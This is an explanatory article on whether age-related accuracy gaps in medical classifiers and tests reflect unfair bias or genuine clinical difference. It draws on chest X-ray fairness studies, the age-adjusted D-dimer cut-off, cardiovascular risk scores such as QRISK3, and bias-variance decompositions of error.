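# When a medical classifier is less accurate for some ages: unfair bias or genuine clinical difference

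## What is an age gap in a medical classifier, and why do people disagree about it?

A medical classifier is a computer program that takes information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a heart tracing or a set of blood results, and estimates whether the patient has a particular condition. Many classifiers have an age gap, which is a difference in measured performance between age groups. For example, some are less reliable for old people, and others raise more false alarms in young children. Some researchers take a gap as evidence that the classifier is biased against the patients it serves less well. Others argue that disease can look different, and be harder to spot, at different ages, so even a carefully built classifier would show a gap. Which explanation is right affects what a developer should try to fix and whether those patients have grounds for complaint.

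### How a classifier works

Developers usually build a classifier by training it on examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an X-ray, with a label, the diagnosis treated as correct. Training adjusts the program's internal settings until its outputs closely match the labels. The finished classifier then gives each new patient a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of disease. To sort patients into sick and healthy, someone has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every patient whose score is above it.

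Labels are often less reliable than the phrase "correct answer" suggests. Most labels in the large public X-ray collections came from software that searches radiologists' written reports for disease names. This software can misread a phrase like "no evidence of pneumonia". Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. Each radiologist agreed with about half of the labels. Published performance figures generally measure agreement with the labels, including any that are wrong.

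### Measuring performance

The table gives invented counts for one classifier and one disease. A hospital ran the classifier on 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients and later found out who had the disease.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Sick, but missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, but flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy, and cleared | 810 | 630 |

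Prevalence is the share of a group that has the disease, which is 10% for the younger patients here and 30% for the older ones. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, which is 80% in both groups (80 of 100 and 240 of 300). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, which is 90% in both. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the classifier then flags more patients, both sick and healthy.

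Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require choosing one. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

A classifier is well calibrated if, at every level of risk it states, the proportion of patients who have the disease matches that risk. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but make the stated risks badly wrong.

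### Comparing groups

To look for an age gap, an evaluator calculates these figures separately for each age band. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, write that any difference between groups is usually treated as evidence of unfairness. They consider equal performance an unreliable guide to fairness when the data accurately represent groups whose health differs. Even someone who wants equality has to choose which of several measures should be equal.

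Equalized odds requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it with the idea that group membership may affect the prediction only through the condition itself. The classifier in the table meets this requirement because sick patients have the same chance of being flagged at either age, and healthy patients also have the same chance at either age.

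Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. The classifier in the table fails this test because it flags 17% of the younger patients and 31% of the older. Parity is an odd goal for diagnosis here, because the older patients are sick three times as often. In *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2022) consider the criterion suited to allocating resources such as vaccines or transplants, and also useful where the labels reflect historical bias.

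Calibration by group requires the stated risks to be accurate within each group. A doctor who reads "20%" should be able to trust that number whether the patient is 30 or 80.

A classifier generally cannot have both equalized odds and calibration by group when prevalence differs between the groups, though both seem like properties a fair classifier should have. The table shows why in the simple case where the doctor sees only a flag. Among the younger patients, 80 of the 170 flagged are sick, or 47%. Among the older patients, 240 of the 310 flagged are sick, or 77%. The error rates are the same in both groups, but because prevalence differs, a flagged older patient is more likely to be sick than a flagged younger one. Suppose the hospital wanted 47% of flagged patients to be sick in both groups, while still catching 240 of the sick older patients. The program would have to flag 270 healthy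 older people instead of 70, which would lower specificity in that group from 90% to 61%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the connection into a formula, working on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend:

false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × sensitivity

Suppose a classifier has the same sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and the same positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are sick) in two groups. If prevalence differs between the groups, the false positive rate (the share of healthy people flagged) must differ too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. Scores can be calibrated within each group, and also have the same average across groups for sick people and the same average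 across groups for healthy people, only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence. The prevalence of many diseases changes with age, so this conflict is common for age groups, and a critic can usually find a reasonable criterion that a classifier fails.

### Gaps run in both directions

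Rafferty and Rajan's results on chest X-rays suggest that classifiers don't always perform worst for the oldest patients. They trained a classifier on each of several public collections and compared performance across three age bands in the three collections that record age: CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 (from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH) and PadChest (from a hospital in Spain). The table gives the AUC, averaged over six categories of finding, with each band's share of the collection in brackets.

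| Collection | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.597 (19.1%) | 0.883 (48.6%) | 0.746 (32.3%) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.851 (31.8%) | 0.938 (56.3%) | 0.612 (11.9%) |
| PadChest | 0.682 (6.3%) | 0.966 (31.1%) | 0.824 (62.6%) |

The middle age band had the highest AUC in every dataset. The youngest patients had the lowest AUC in CheXpert and PadChest, while the oldest had the lowest in ChestX-ray14.

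Rafferty and Rajan write that the under-40s did worst in all three collections. But in their figures for ChestX-ray14, the under-40s were not the worst group on either AUC or the F1 score, a single number that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are really sick (0.622 for the youngest, 0.470 for the oldest). The average of the two error rates was almost the same for the youngest and the oldest, at 49.3% and 48.8%, and far above the middle band's 19.1%. The oldest patients had the highest sensitivity of any band, 92.1%, but a specificity of 10.3%, because the classifier flagged nearly everyone over 65. An evaluator who looked only at missed disease would have concluded that it served old people best.

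They attribute the gaps to having too few examples from the age bands with worse results. That explanation fits the oldest patients in ChestX-ray14 but fits PadChest poorly, where people over 65 make up nearly two thirds of the collection, twice the share of the 40 to 64 band, and still score 0.14 lower than that band. Some of the figures are also rough. The PadChest result for the under-40s comes from about 130 test images across six categories.

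An earlier study, *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), found a similar reversal when it compared sensitivity across five age bands, disease by disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, sensitivity was most often below the median of the bands for patients under 40. In the NIH collection, it was most often below the median for patients aged 60 to 80, and those aged 20 to 40 did best. Rafferty and Rajan found high sensitivity in old patients using a different selection of images and diseases from the NIH collection, which is a reason for caution about both results. *CheXclusion* also tested whether classifiers did better on a disease for groups that made up more of the patients with it. Only 6 of the 33 correlations were statistically significant, but five of those six concerned age bands, so a group's share of the patients with a disease may matter more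 for age than the overall result implies.

The pattern is just as mixed elsewhere in medicine:

- *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a commercial tool, developed for adults, on children. Specificity was 74% at ages 2 to 6 and 90.3% at ages 7 to 14, with similar sensitivity, so the youngest children bore more of the false alarms.
- Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, found gaps against older patients. A model that predicts death in intensive care had an AUC of 0.89 overall and 0.86 for patients over 75, and one that predicts the failure of a transplanted kidney scored 0.96 for younger patients and 0.93 for older ones.
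- In *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for cancer detection, the weak spots moved with the test data: ages 40 to 60 and over 80 in one set of scans, 20 to 40 and 60 to 80 in another.

Sometimes even the existence of a gap depends on the method used to look for it. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* examined models that predict which hospital patients will fall. A significance test found no difference between age groups, but a common rule of thumb, that one group's result should be at least 80% of another's, did find violations. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) also point out, in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, that the standard measure of calibration error gets worse with fewer test patients. An age band can therefore look badly calibrated merely because it has few patients.

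### Two explanations of the same gap

Suppose the gap is real. Ferrante and Echeveste put the next problem as a question: "Is it biased or is it just more difficult?"

One explanation is that the classifier works poorly for that age group because of how it was built. The developers may have had too few patients of that age, the labels for those patients may contain more mistakes, or the classifier may have learned to rely on a cue that works only for other ages. A better classifier would then close all or most of the gap. The other explanation is that the disease is harder to detect in that group from the information available. Even the best possible classifier would then make some errors, which statisticians call irreducible error.

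The kidney model's weaker predictions for old patients might have a medical cause. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and Roller and colleagues note that the estimate is less reliable in frail patients with little muscle, many of whom are old. They suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it. If it is right, the limitation is in the blood test, and adding more old patients to the training data might not help much. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* gives a similar explanation for a heart-tracing classifier that did best in patients under 40 and worst in women over 75. Young people more often have normal tracings, which have simpler patterns.

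Comparing a model with human experts can partly show whether an age gap reflects clinical difficulty. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) compared a model with three experts on chest X-rays. Both the model and the experts were less accurate in the two older of four age groups, as expected if older patients' X-rays are harder to read. But the difference between the best and worst age groups was 11.8 to 14.4 percentage points for the unaided experts and only 5.7 for the model. Much of the experts' gap was therefore apparently avoidable, which makes it a poor measure of how large a gap has to remain. Experts and models may also both do worse on an age group because they learned mostly from patients of other ages.

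Both explanations can be true at once. A disease may be harder to see in very old patients, and the developers may also have included too few of them for the classifier to learn the signs that are visible. The useful question is then how much of the gap comes from each cause.

That is a factual question, and answering it would not settle the moral question of whether anyone is wronged. Even if a classifier were proved to miss more pneumonia in patients over 80 because ageing lungs make it harder to detect, a hospital that relied on the classifier and offered those patients no second test might still be treating them unjustly. Another classifier might do badly on children because its developers had no images of children. If every hospital uses it only on adults, it is hard to say whom the gap has harmed. Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness depends on what a model's use does to people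 and is not an inherent property of the model. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative moral complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones, about being treated worse than one should be. An 85-year-old might object that the clinic's program works better for 50-year-olds, or that it is not good enough for her, regardless of how well it works for others. A developer could meet the comparative objection by making the program worse for 50-year-olds, which is called levelling down, but that would not improve her diagnosis.

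## Does disease present differently at different ages?

Many diseases produce different symptoms, blood results or images at different ages, which is called a presentation difference. This can widen the gap in a classifier's accuracy between age groups. Sick patients of a certain age may lack the usual sign, which lowers sensitivity, or healthy patients of that age may have it anyway, which lowers specificity.

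### Signs that change with age

Heart attacks are a well-documented example. *Diagnostic performance of point-of-care and central laboratory cardiac troponin assays* covered 2,163 emergency patients, 125 of whom had a heart attack. Chest pain brought in 85.2% of the younger heart attack patients but only 56.8% of the elderly ones. Those percentages fit counts of 69 in 81 and 25 in 44, so this large difference comes from few people. Another 13.6% of these elderly patients had only vague complaints.

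A review, *Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in Older People*, similarly reports that chest pain is not the main symptom in 44% of older adults with a heart attack. Among hospitalized heart attack patients aged 75 and over, 13% complained mainly of breathing problems and 6% of stomach or bowel trouble.

Heart attack patients without chest pain are more often diagnosed late and more often die in hospital, according to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint statement by international heart societies. *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients with Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* reports that elderly patients without chest pain have twice the risk of death of those with it. Late treatment probably explains some of this, but patients without chest pain may also be sicker to begin with. In the same study, 22.2% of elderly women had no chest pain,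 compared with 12.3% of elderly men. Women tend to have heart attacks later in life than men, so part of what looks like an age difference in symptoms may be a sex difference.

How common these cases are also depends on what counts as chest pain. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, a registry of 3,501 heart attacks in patients of all ages, almost 40% of patients lacked "typical" chest pain, but only 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. For the type of heart attack that shows most clearly on a heart tracing, cardiologists recorded typical pain more often than emergency physicians did. A program trained on such records would partly learn how doctors describe pain.

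Fever is another unreliable sign in old age. Older people with pneumonia or a urinary infection often have a normal or only slightly raised temperature, and the first thing a relative notices may be confusion or a fall. A program that relied heavily on temperature would miss more infections in older patients than in younger ones.

With mammograms, younger women are often at a disadvantage. Dense breast tissue looks white on the image, as tumours do, so it can hide them, and dense tissue is more common before menopause. But age is only a rough guide to density. Some women in their 70s have dense breasts and some in their 40s don't, so an age gap in a mammogram classifier may really be a density gap. (Researchers have also run experiments on breast MRI to look for the causes of an age gap.)

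Brain scans show the second kind of problem, where healthy people have the sign. Normal ageing shrinks the brain somewhat, including regions that Alzheimer's disease also shrinks. A healthy 85-year-old's scan can therefore look more like early dementia than a healthy 60-year-old's, and a classifier that treats shrinkage as a sign of dementia will raise more false alarms among the old. Whether doctors should call such a brain healthy depends partly on whether health means functioning normally for one's age.

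Older patients also more often have several diseases at once, and one can obscure another. Pursuit (2024), a University of Melbourne magazine, gives the example of cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye and make it harder to photograph the retina clearly. A program looking for retinal disease then gets a worse picture, whether or not the retina is healthy. Symptoms can overlap too. Some heart attacks happen because another acute illness has deprived the heart of oxygen or made it work too hard. The *Fifth Universal Definition* notes that patients with this kind of heart attack are less likely to have chest pain and more likely to report breathlessness or the symptoms of the other illness.

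### A blood test with an age gap

An age gap doesn't require machine learning. The D-dimer test has a large one, and doctors have studied it for more than twenty years.

D-dimer is a fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. Emergency doctors measure it when they suspect a clot in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism) or in a deep vein of the leg. They first judge from symptoms and history how likely a clot is. If a clot isn't highly likely and the D-dimer level is below a cut-off, traditionally 500 micrograms per litre, they can rule one out without a scan. A higher level means that the patient needs a scan, but it doesn't prove that there is a clot, because infection, cancer, injury and recent surgery also raise D-dimer.

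D-dimer also rises with age in people who have no clot. *Raising the D-dimer bar* (Fatah, Catella and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from a pooled analysis of 12,497 patients in 13 groups. At the fixed cut-off, specificity was 66.8% in patients under 50 and 14.7% in those over 80, so about two thirds of the younger patients without a clot could avoid a scan, compared with about one in seven of the oldest.

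The proposed remedy was a cut-off that rises with age. From the age of 50, the doctor multiplies the patient's age by ten, so the cut-off is 600 for a 60-year-old and 800 for an 80-year-old. *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Van Es and colleagues, 2014) reports the ADJUST-PE study, which tested this rule and enrolled 3,346 patients at 19 hospitals in four European countries. Doctors did not scan or treat patients whose level was above 500 but below their age-adjusted cut-off, and the researchers followed these patients for three months to see whether a clot appeared.

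The main danger was missed clots. The researchers had decided in advance to call the rule safe only if the true rate of later clots in this group was very unlikely to exceed 3%. Of the 331 patients followed without blood thinners, one (0.3%) had a clot, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 1.7%.

Patients aged 75 and over benefited most. The fixed cut-off ruled out a clot in 43 (6.4%) of the 673 patients in this age group whose clot risk was not high, while the age-adjusted cut-off ruled one out in 200 (29.7%). None of the 157 extra patients turned out to have a clot.

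Le Gal, Robert-Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Adjusted D-Dimer Cutoff Levels to Rule Out Deep Vein Thrombosis*, found much the same for leg clots in 3,205 patients. In those aged 75 and over, the age-adjusted cut-off raised the share with a negative test from 33 of 379 (8.7%) to 99 of 379 (26.1%), again with no missed clots. The study met the 3% safety limit across all ages, but the evidence is weaker for the oldest patients. Only 66 of them tested negative solely because of the new cut-off, and by the study's own statistical method, no clots among 66 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5%.

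The age-adjusted rule closes part of the gap. In the pooled analysis that Fatah and colleagues report, it raised specificity in patients over 80 from 14.7% to 35.2%, removing about two fifths of the difference from the under-50s, while sensitivity stayed above 97%. The rest of the gap remains because D-dimer levels in older people with clots overlap more with the levels in those without. Doctors could raise the cut-off further, but at some point they would miss more clots.

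The test's age gap is therefore a genuine clinical difference, and part of it was still avoidable. The biology of old patients caused the gap, but doctors reduced it by adjusting the cut-off for age, which made the same blood test more useful.

The fixed cut-off may also fail younger patients, by missing clots. *Age-related diagnostic value of D-dimer testing and the role of inflammation*, a study of 500 patients with suspected leg clots, found that sensitivity was 16.8 percentage points lower in patients under 60 than in older ones, while specificity was 27.9 points higher. Halving the cut-off for the younger group would have reduced missed clots by 40% in the upper leg veins and 50% in the lower ones. The lower sensitivity in younger patients is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect sensitivity that Fatah and colleagues describe at every age. One likely reason for the difference is that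 the study counted small clots and clots low in the leg, which release less D-dimer, whereas the figures they describe came from patients with suspected lung clots.

An age-adjusted cut-off is reliable only if the measurement is. Laboratories use more than 30 commercial D-dimer tests, whose results don't agree well. Fatah and colleagues describe an 86-year-old with a lung clot whose result ranged from 590 to 1,170 across five of these tests. All five results are above the old cut-off of 500, so the patient would have been sent for a scan whichever test was used. With the age-adjusted cut-off of 860, the lowest result would have counted as negative.

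Age-dependent cut-offs exist elsewhere in medicine. For diagnosing one type of heart attack from a heart tracing, the *Fifth Universal Definition* requires part of the line to rise by at least 2.5 millimetres in men under 40 and at least 2 millimetres in men of 40 and over. These cut-offs apply to two of the tracing's leads.

### Risk scores in old age

Like the D-dimer test, which detects existing disease, risk scores that predict future disease do worse in old age. QRISK3, which the health guidance body for England and Wales recommends, uses age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other factors to estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors use it to decide which patients to offer statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

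In *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (2022), Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues tested CRISK on the records of about 968,000 people in the UK. They measured how well it ranked people by risk (its discrimination) with the C-statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time.

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All ages (25 to 84) | 0.863 | 0.832 |
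| 25 to 44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45 to 64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65 to 74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75 to 84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |

The overall figure is higher than the figure for any single age band because many of the comparisons across all ages are between a young person and an old one, and age alone usually ranks those pairs correctly. Within a band, everyone is of similar age, so the score depends on weaker clues. Age helps even less in the two oldest bands, which cover ten years each, compared with twenty for the younger ones. Some of the fall in the table therefore comes from how the researchers drew the bands rather than from the score failing in old people.

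QRISK3 also overestimates risk in older people because it doesn't account for the fact that they often die of something else before they can have a heart attack or stroke. Livingstone and colleagues built a new score, CRISK, that uses the same factors but accounts for other causes of death. A second version added a measure of how many other serious diseases a person had. Both gave more accurate estimates than QRISK3 for older people, especially for women, for whom the second version's estimates were excellent.

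Correcting a known flaw in the model fixed much of the calibration problem, but neither version ranked older people much better than QRISK3 did. For women aged 75 to 84, the C-statistic was 0.613 with QRISK3, 0.614 with CRISK and 0.616 with the second version. For men of that age, the second version was slightly worse than QRISK3, at 0.570 against 0.590.

Other scores have the same difficulty. *Stroke risk in older British men* tested four scores on men aged 60 to 79, including QRISK3 and two designed specifically for stroke. All four had C-statistics between 0.63 and 0.66. According to *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, QR4, a successor to QRISK3, ranks people across all ages almost exactly as well as QRISK3 does (0.864 against 0.862 for women in England).

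When several models built in different ways all rank older people's risk poorly, the most likely explanation is that the information they use doesn't separate older people well. By 75, most people have raised blood pressure or some other risk factor, so these factors no longer help much to predict who will fall ill first. The models use much the same information, so older people's risk may still be predictable from something else, such as a scan of the arteries.

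QRISK3 also ranks people by risk less accurately when they have several diseases at once. Its C-statistic was 0.861 for women with none of the other serious diseases that Livingstone and colleagues counted, and 0.754 for women with the most. For men, it fell from 0.824 to 0.695. People with many diseases are usually older, so these differences partly reflect the effect of age.

The weak ranking matters because age puts nearly every older person above the treatment threshold. The score does little to help a doctor judge which 80-year-olds would benefit most from a statin.

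### Do human readers have the same trouble?

In the chest X-ray study described earlier, *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI*, the three radiologists working alone had accuracy gaps of about 12 to 14 percentage points between age groups, more than twice the model's. Their accuracy differed by less than 3 points between racial groups and by less than 1.6 points between women and men. A real change in how older chests look is a more natural explanation than radiologists being worse on groups they know less well, because unfamiliarity alone would be unlikely to make age stand out so much.

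The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because there were at most 406 X-rays to cover four age groups and 26 kinds of finding. Accuracy is also a poor measure here if it counts findings correctly marked absent as well as those correctly marked present, because it then depends on how common each finding is. Suppose a radiologist spots 60% of the findings that are present and correctly rules out 95% of those that aren't. If a finding is present in 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, the radiologist's accuracy for it is 91.5% in the younger group and 84.5% in the older group, despite reading both groups' X-rays equally well. Older patients usually have more findings, so this could explain some of the age gap.

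The radiologists' age gaps shrank to between 8.5 and 10.8 points when they could see the model's answers. The X-rays were the same, so they probably contained at least some of the information the radiologists had missed in older patients. Alternatively, the radiologists may have learned from the model's answers how labels were applied in the dataset. The model had trained on many images from the same source and could have learned its labelling conventions, but the radiologists working alone did not have that chance. This would also help explain why the model's gap was smaller to begin with.

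Even if humans and models had the same age gap in accuracy, the gap might still be avoidable, since both may have learned too little about the same age group. Errors in the labels can also hide a gap. If the experts who checked the labels missed the same faint signs in old patients as the humans and models being tested, those misses aren't counted as errors. A better comparison would use a diagnosis that doesn't come from reading the X-ray, such as one from a CT scan taken on the same day.

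### The trouble with "atypical presentation"

Doctors often call a heart attack without chest pain an "atypical presentation". Critics object that the phrase treats younger adults, and often men, as the norm. An older patient's symptoms may be typical for that age.

The *Fifth Universal Definition* now discourages the terms "typical" and "atypical", on the grounds that doctors more often apply "atypical" to women's symptoms, which may delay their diagnosis. The same argument applies to age. If more than 40% of elderly heart attack patients arrive with a complaint other than chest pain, a doctor who thinks of such cases as exceptions will be slow to look for them.

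The objection matters for classifiers because whether a disease is "harder to detect" in old people depends on what information the classifier is given. Suppose a hospital's intake form has a box for chest pain but none for sudden confusion or unusual tiredness. A program that uses the form will detect heart attacks less reliably in older patients, and extra training data won't help. The difficulty is real given that form, but it comes from a choice about which symptoms to record, made with a certain kind of patient in mind.

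This argument has limits. The *Fifth Universal Definition* notes that most older people with a heart attack do have chest pain, so the standard description isn't limited to younger adults. Some age differences also don't depend on whom medicine treats as normal. Dense tissue, for example, hides a tumour on a mammogram regardless of which women the textbooks describe. The argument is more convincing for symptoms, which someone has to ask about, notice and write down, than for images and blood chemistry.

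Whether a heart attack seems to have had no symptoms can depend on whether anyone asks the patient about them. When researchers scan the hearts of people over 70 in the general population, they find signs of an earlier, unrecognized heart attack in about one in five, compared with 3% in one study of middle-aged people without symptoms. Older people have had more years to have a heart attack, so this gap isn't a direct measure of how symptoms differ with age. The *Fifth Universal Definition* also warns that calling these heart attacks "silent" can be misleading, because many of the patients remember symptoms when asked. Some hadn't thought the symptoms were serious, and others saw a doctor who missed the diagnosis.

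Doctors also know less about disease in old age because researchers have often left older people out of clinical studies. Sometimes researchers set an upper age limit, but more often they exclude people for reasons that become more common with age, such as kidney disease or being unable to consent.

This happened even in ADJUST-PE, a study meant to improve a test for older people. Righini and colleagues assessed 4,420 patients and excluded 1,074, including 301 who couldn't give informed consent and 88 with kidney failure, for whom the scan's dye is risky. Many exclusions like these are reasonable. The published counts don't give the ages of those excluded, but confusion, dementia and kidney failure are all more common in old age. The 75-year-olds who remained were probably healthier than those an emergency doctor usually sees. Other illnesses raise D-dimer, so the test may rule out clots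 in fewer patients in ordinary practice.

Leaving out older people can also hide an age difference. Fatah and colleagues describe a study of another D-dimer test that excluded everyone over 80. In that study, the age-adjusted cut-off ruled out a clot in only 1.9% more patients, compared with 11.6% more in ADJUST-PE. They suggest that the exclusion may explain the small benefit. A doctor who read only that study might conclude that adjusting for age helps very little.

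The data used to build medical programs have similar gaps. The records that Livingstone and colleagues used stop at age 84, so they can't show how QRISK3 performs in anyone older. Pursuit reports that older adults are often poorly represented in training data except for diseases of old age, and that programs trained mostly on young, healthy people frequently miss or misread sleep disorders in older patients. Older people's sleep may well be harder to interpret, but nobody can say how much harder until developers train and test programs on enough older people.

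## Would the best possible model be equally accurate at every age?

A model built from unlimited, accurate records of patients of every age would still make some mistakes, because patients with the same recorded information don't all have the same diagnosis. There is no general reason to expect those mistakes to be equally common at every age. The size of any gap in accuracy between age groups would depend on the information the model receives, the patients in each group and the measure of accuracy used.

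### Three sources of error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts, and Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, apply the same split to medicine. It is simplest for a model that states a probability. Count a sick patient as 1 and a healthy one as 0, subtract the stated probability, and square the result. The average of these squares over a group is the Brier score, and its expected value has three components:

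expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

"Expected" means averaged over all the training sets the developer could have collected. Bias is the difference between the model's average prediction over those training sets and the patient's true risk given the inputs. Bias here is a statistical term and doesn't imply unfairness. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error is the error that remains even when the predicted risk is exactly right, because a patient with a 30% risk either has the disease or doesn't.

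Suppose 30% of a group of 80-year-olds with identical test results have the disease. The best prediction is 30%, which gives an irreducible error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If half of the possible training sets lead to a prediction of 10% and the other half to 30%, the average prediction is 20%, so the squared bias is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Each prediction is 10 percentage points from that average, so the variance is also 0.01, and the total error is 0.23.

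Training on more patients reduces variance. It reduces bias only if a shortage of patients caused the bias, for example because the model fitted the majority's pattern and so fitted a small group's poorly. A model too simple to fit both patterns will stay biased however many patients it learns from, and so will one trained on systematically wrong labels. Irreducible error falls only if the model receives more or better information about each patient.

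Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more data on a non-medical task, predicting from census records whether someone earned over $50,000. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed shrank by 40%. Extending the trend to unlimited data, they estimated that this gap would level off at about 4 percentage points, while the gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, roughly what they had measured. Some of what remains may be irreducible and some may come from the type of model they used, but the trend alone isn't enough to tell how much comes from each.

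The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and irreducible error, and these differences can cancel out. If a disease is harder to detect in old patients but the model fits young patients badly, both groups could have the same error rate. Equal error rates therefore don't show that a model is as good as it could be for either group.

A group can also have a low Brier score just because few of its members are sick. The model in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) predicted which hospital patients would have a positive blood culture, a laboratory test for microbes in the blood. Its Brier score was 0.019 for children and 0.114 for adults, where lower is better. However, 2% of the children had a positive culture, compared with 14% of the adults. Assigning every child the average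 risk for children would give a score of about 0.0195, and doing the same for adults would give about 0.122. The model improved on these scores by about 7% in adults and less than 2% in children, so it was arguably less useful for children despite their much better Brier score.

### One marker, two ages

An accuracy gap between age groups can be partly avoidable and partly irreducible. In an invented example, the level of a blood marker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Healthy people average 0 at any age. Sick young people average 2.0, but sick old people average only 1.2, so their levels overlap more with those of healthy people. Half of each age group is sick, and a missed case counts as much as a false alarm. The best cut-off is then halfway between the sick and healthy averages, at 1.0 for the young and 0.6 for the old.

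| Patients and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, cut-off 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Old, cut-off 1.0 | 58% | 84% | 29% |
| Old, cut-off 0.6 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Old, two markers, best cut-off | 84% | 84% | 16% |

If a hospital used the young patients' cut-off for everyone, specificity would be the same in both groups, but sensitivity would be 26 points lower in old patients. Giving old patients their own cut-off removes more than half of that gap but causes more false alarms. Their overall error falls only from 29% to 27%, which removes about an eighth of the gap in overall error between the groups. How much the wrong cut-off matters therefore depends on whether missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. For many serious diseases it is, so the gain in sensitivity would be valuable.

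The rest of the gap arises because sick and healthy old people have overlapping marker values. Changing the cut-off or measuring the same marker in more patients cannot close it, but adding a second marker could. Suppose the second marker's averages in sick and healthy old people are 1.6 apart, and it varies independently of the first marker within each group. Using both markers then gives a separation of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0, which equals the young patients' separation with one marker and closes the gap.

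The gap in accuracy closes completely only if the second marker doesn't also help young patients. If it works equally well in them and the hospital tests everyone for it, their separation rises to about 2.56 and their accuracy to 90%. The gap would then fall from about 12 points to 6, and the classifier would be more accurate for both groups than before.

The error that was "irreducible" with one marker was reducible with two, although the disease hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of error as the effect of variables that nobody has measured. Petersen and colleagues give two common medical reasons why it differs between groups:

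- Something may obscure the measurement more in one group, as breast tissue does on women's chest X-rays.
- An unrecorded cause may matter more in one group, such as the other diseases that many older patients have.

The example works because its bell curves are known exactly. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that the best possible classifier is usually unavailable in practice, so researchers often can't measure irreducible error or bias directly.

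### When only the mix of patients differs

The best possible model can be less accurate at some ages even if a disease looks the same at every age. Suppose a given chest X-ray image carries the same risk of disease whatever the patient's age. Some images are clear, with a risk of either 5% or 95%, so the best guess is right 95% of the time. Others are borderline, with a risk of either 30% or 70%, so the best guess is right 70% of the time.

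The best possible model might be right for 95% of patients with clear images and 70% of patients with unclear ones. If 80% of young patients have clear images, the model is right for 90% of them (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%). If only 40% of old patients do, it is right for 80% of them (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%). The model is then wrong twice as often for old patients, even though it treats identical images the same way and nobody could make it more accurate without more information.

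A test's sensitivity and specificity usually change with the mix of patients, although textbooks often treat them as fixed. Early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease, so a test will have lower sensitivity in a group with a larger share of early cases. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, warning that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice.

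Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give a real example, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. They estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 people in a US health survey and considered a rule of screening everyone with a risk above 1.5%, roughly the point at which earlier research suggests screening starts to do more good than harm. The rule would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. The rates differ, even with the same threshold for everyone and a model that took race and ethnicity into account, because a larger share of White patients with diabetes had a low estimated risk.

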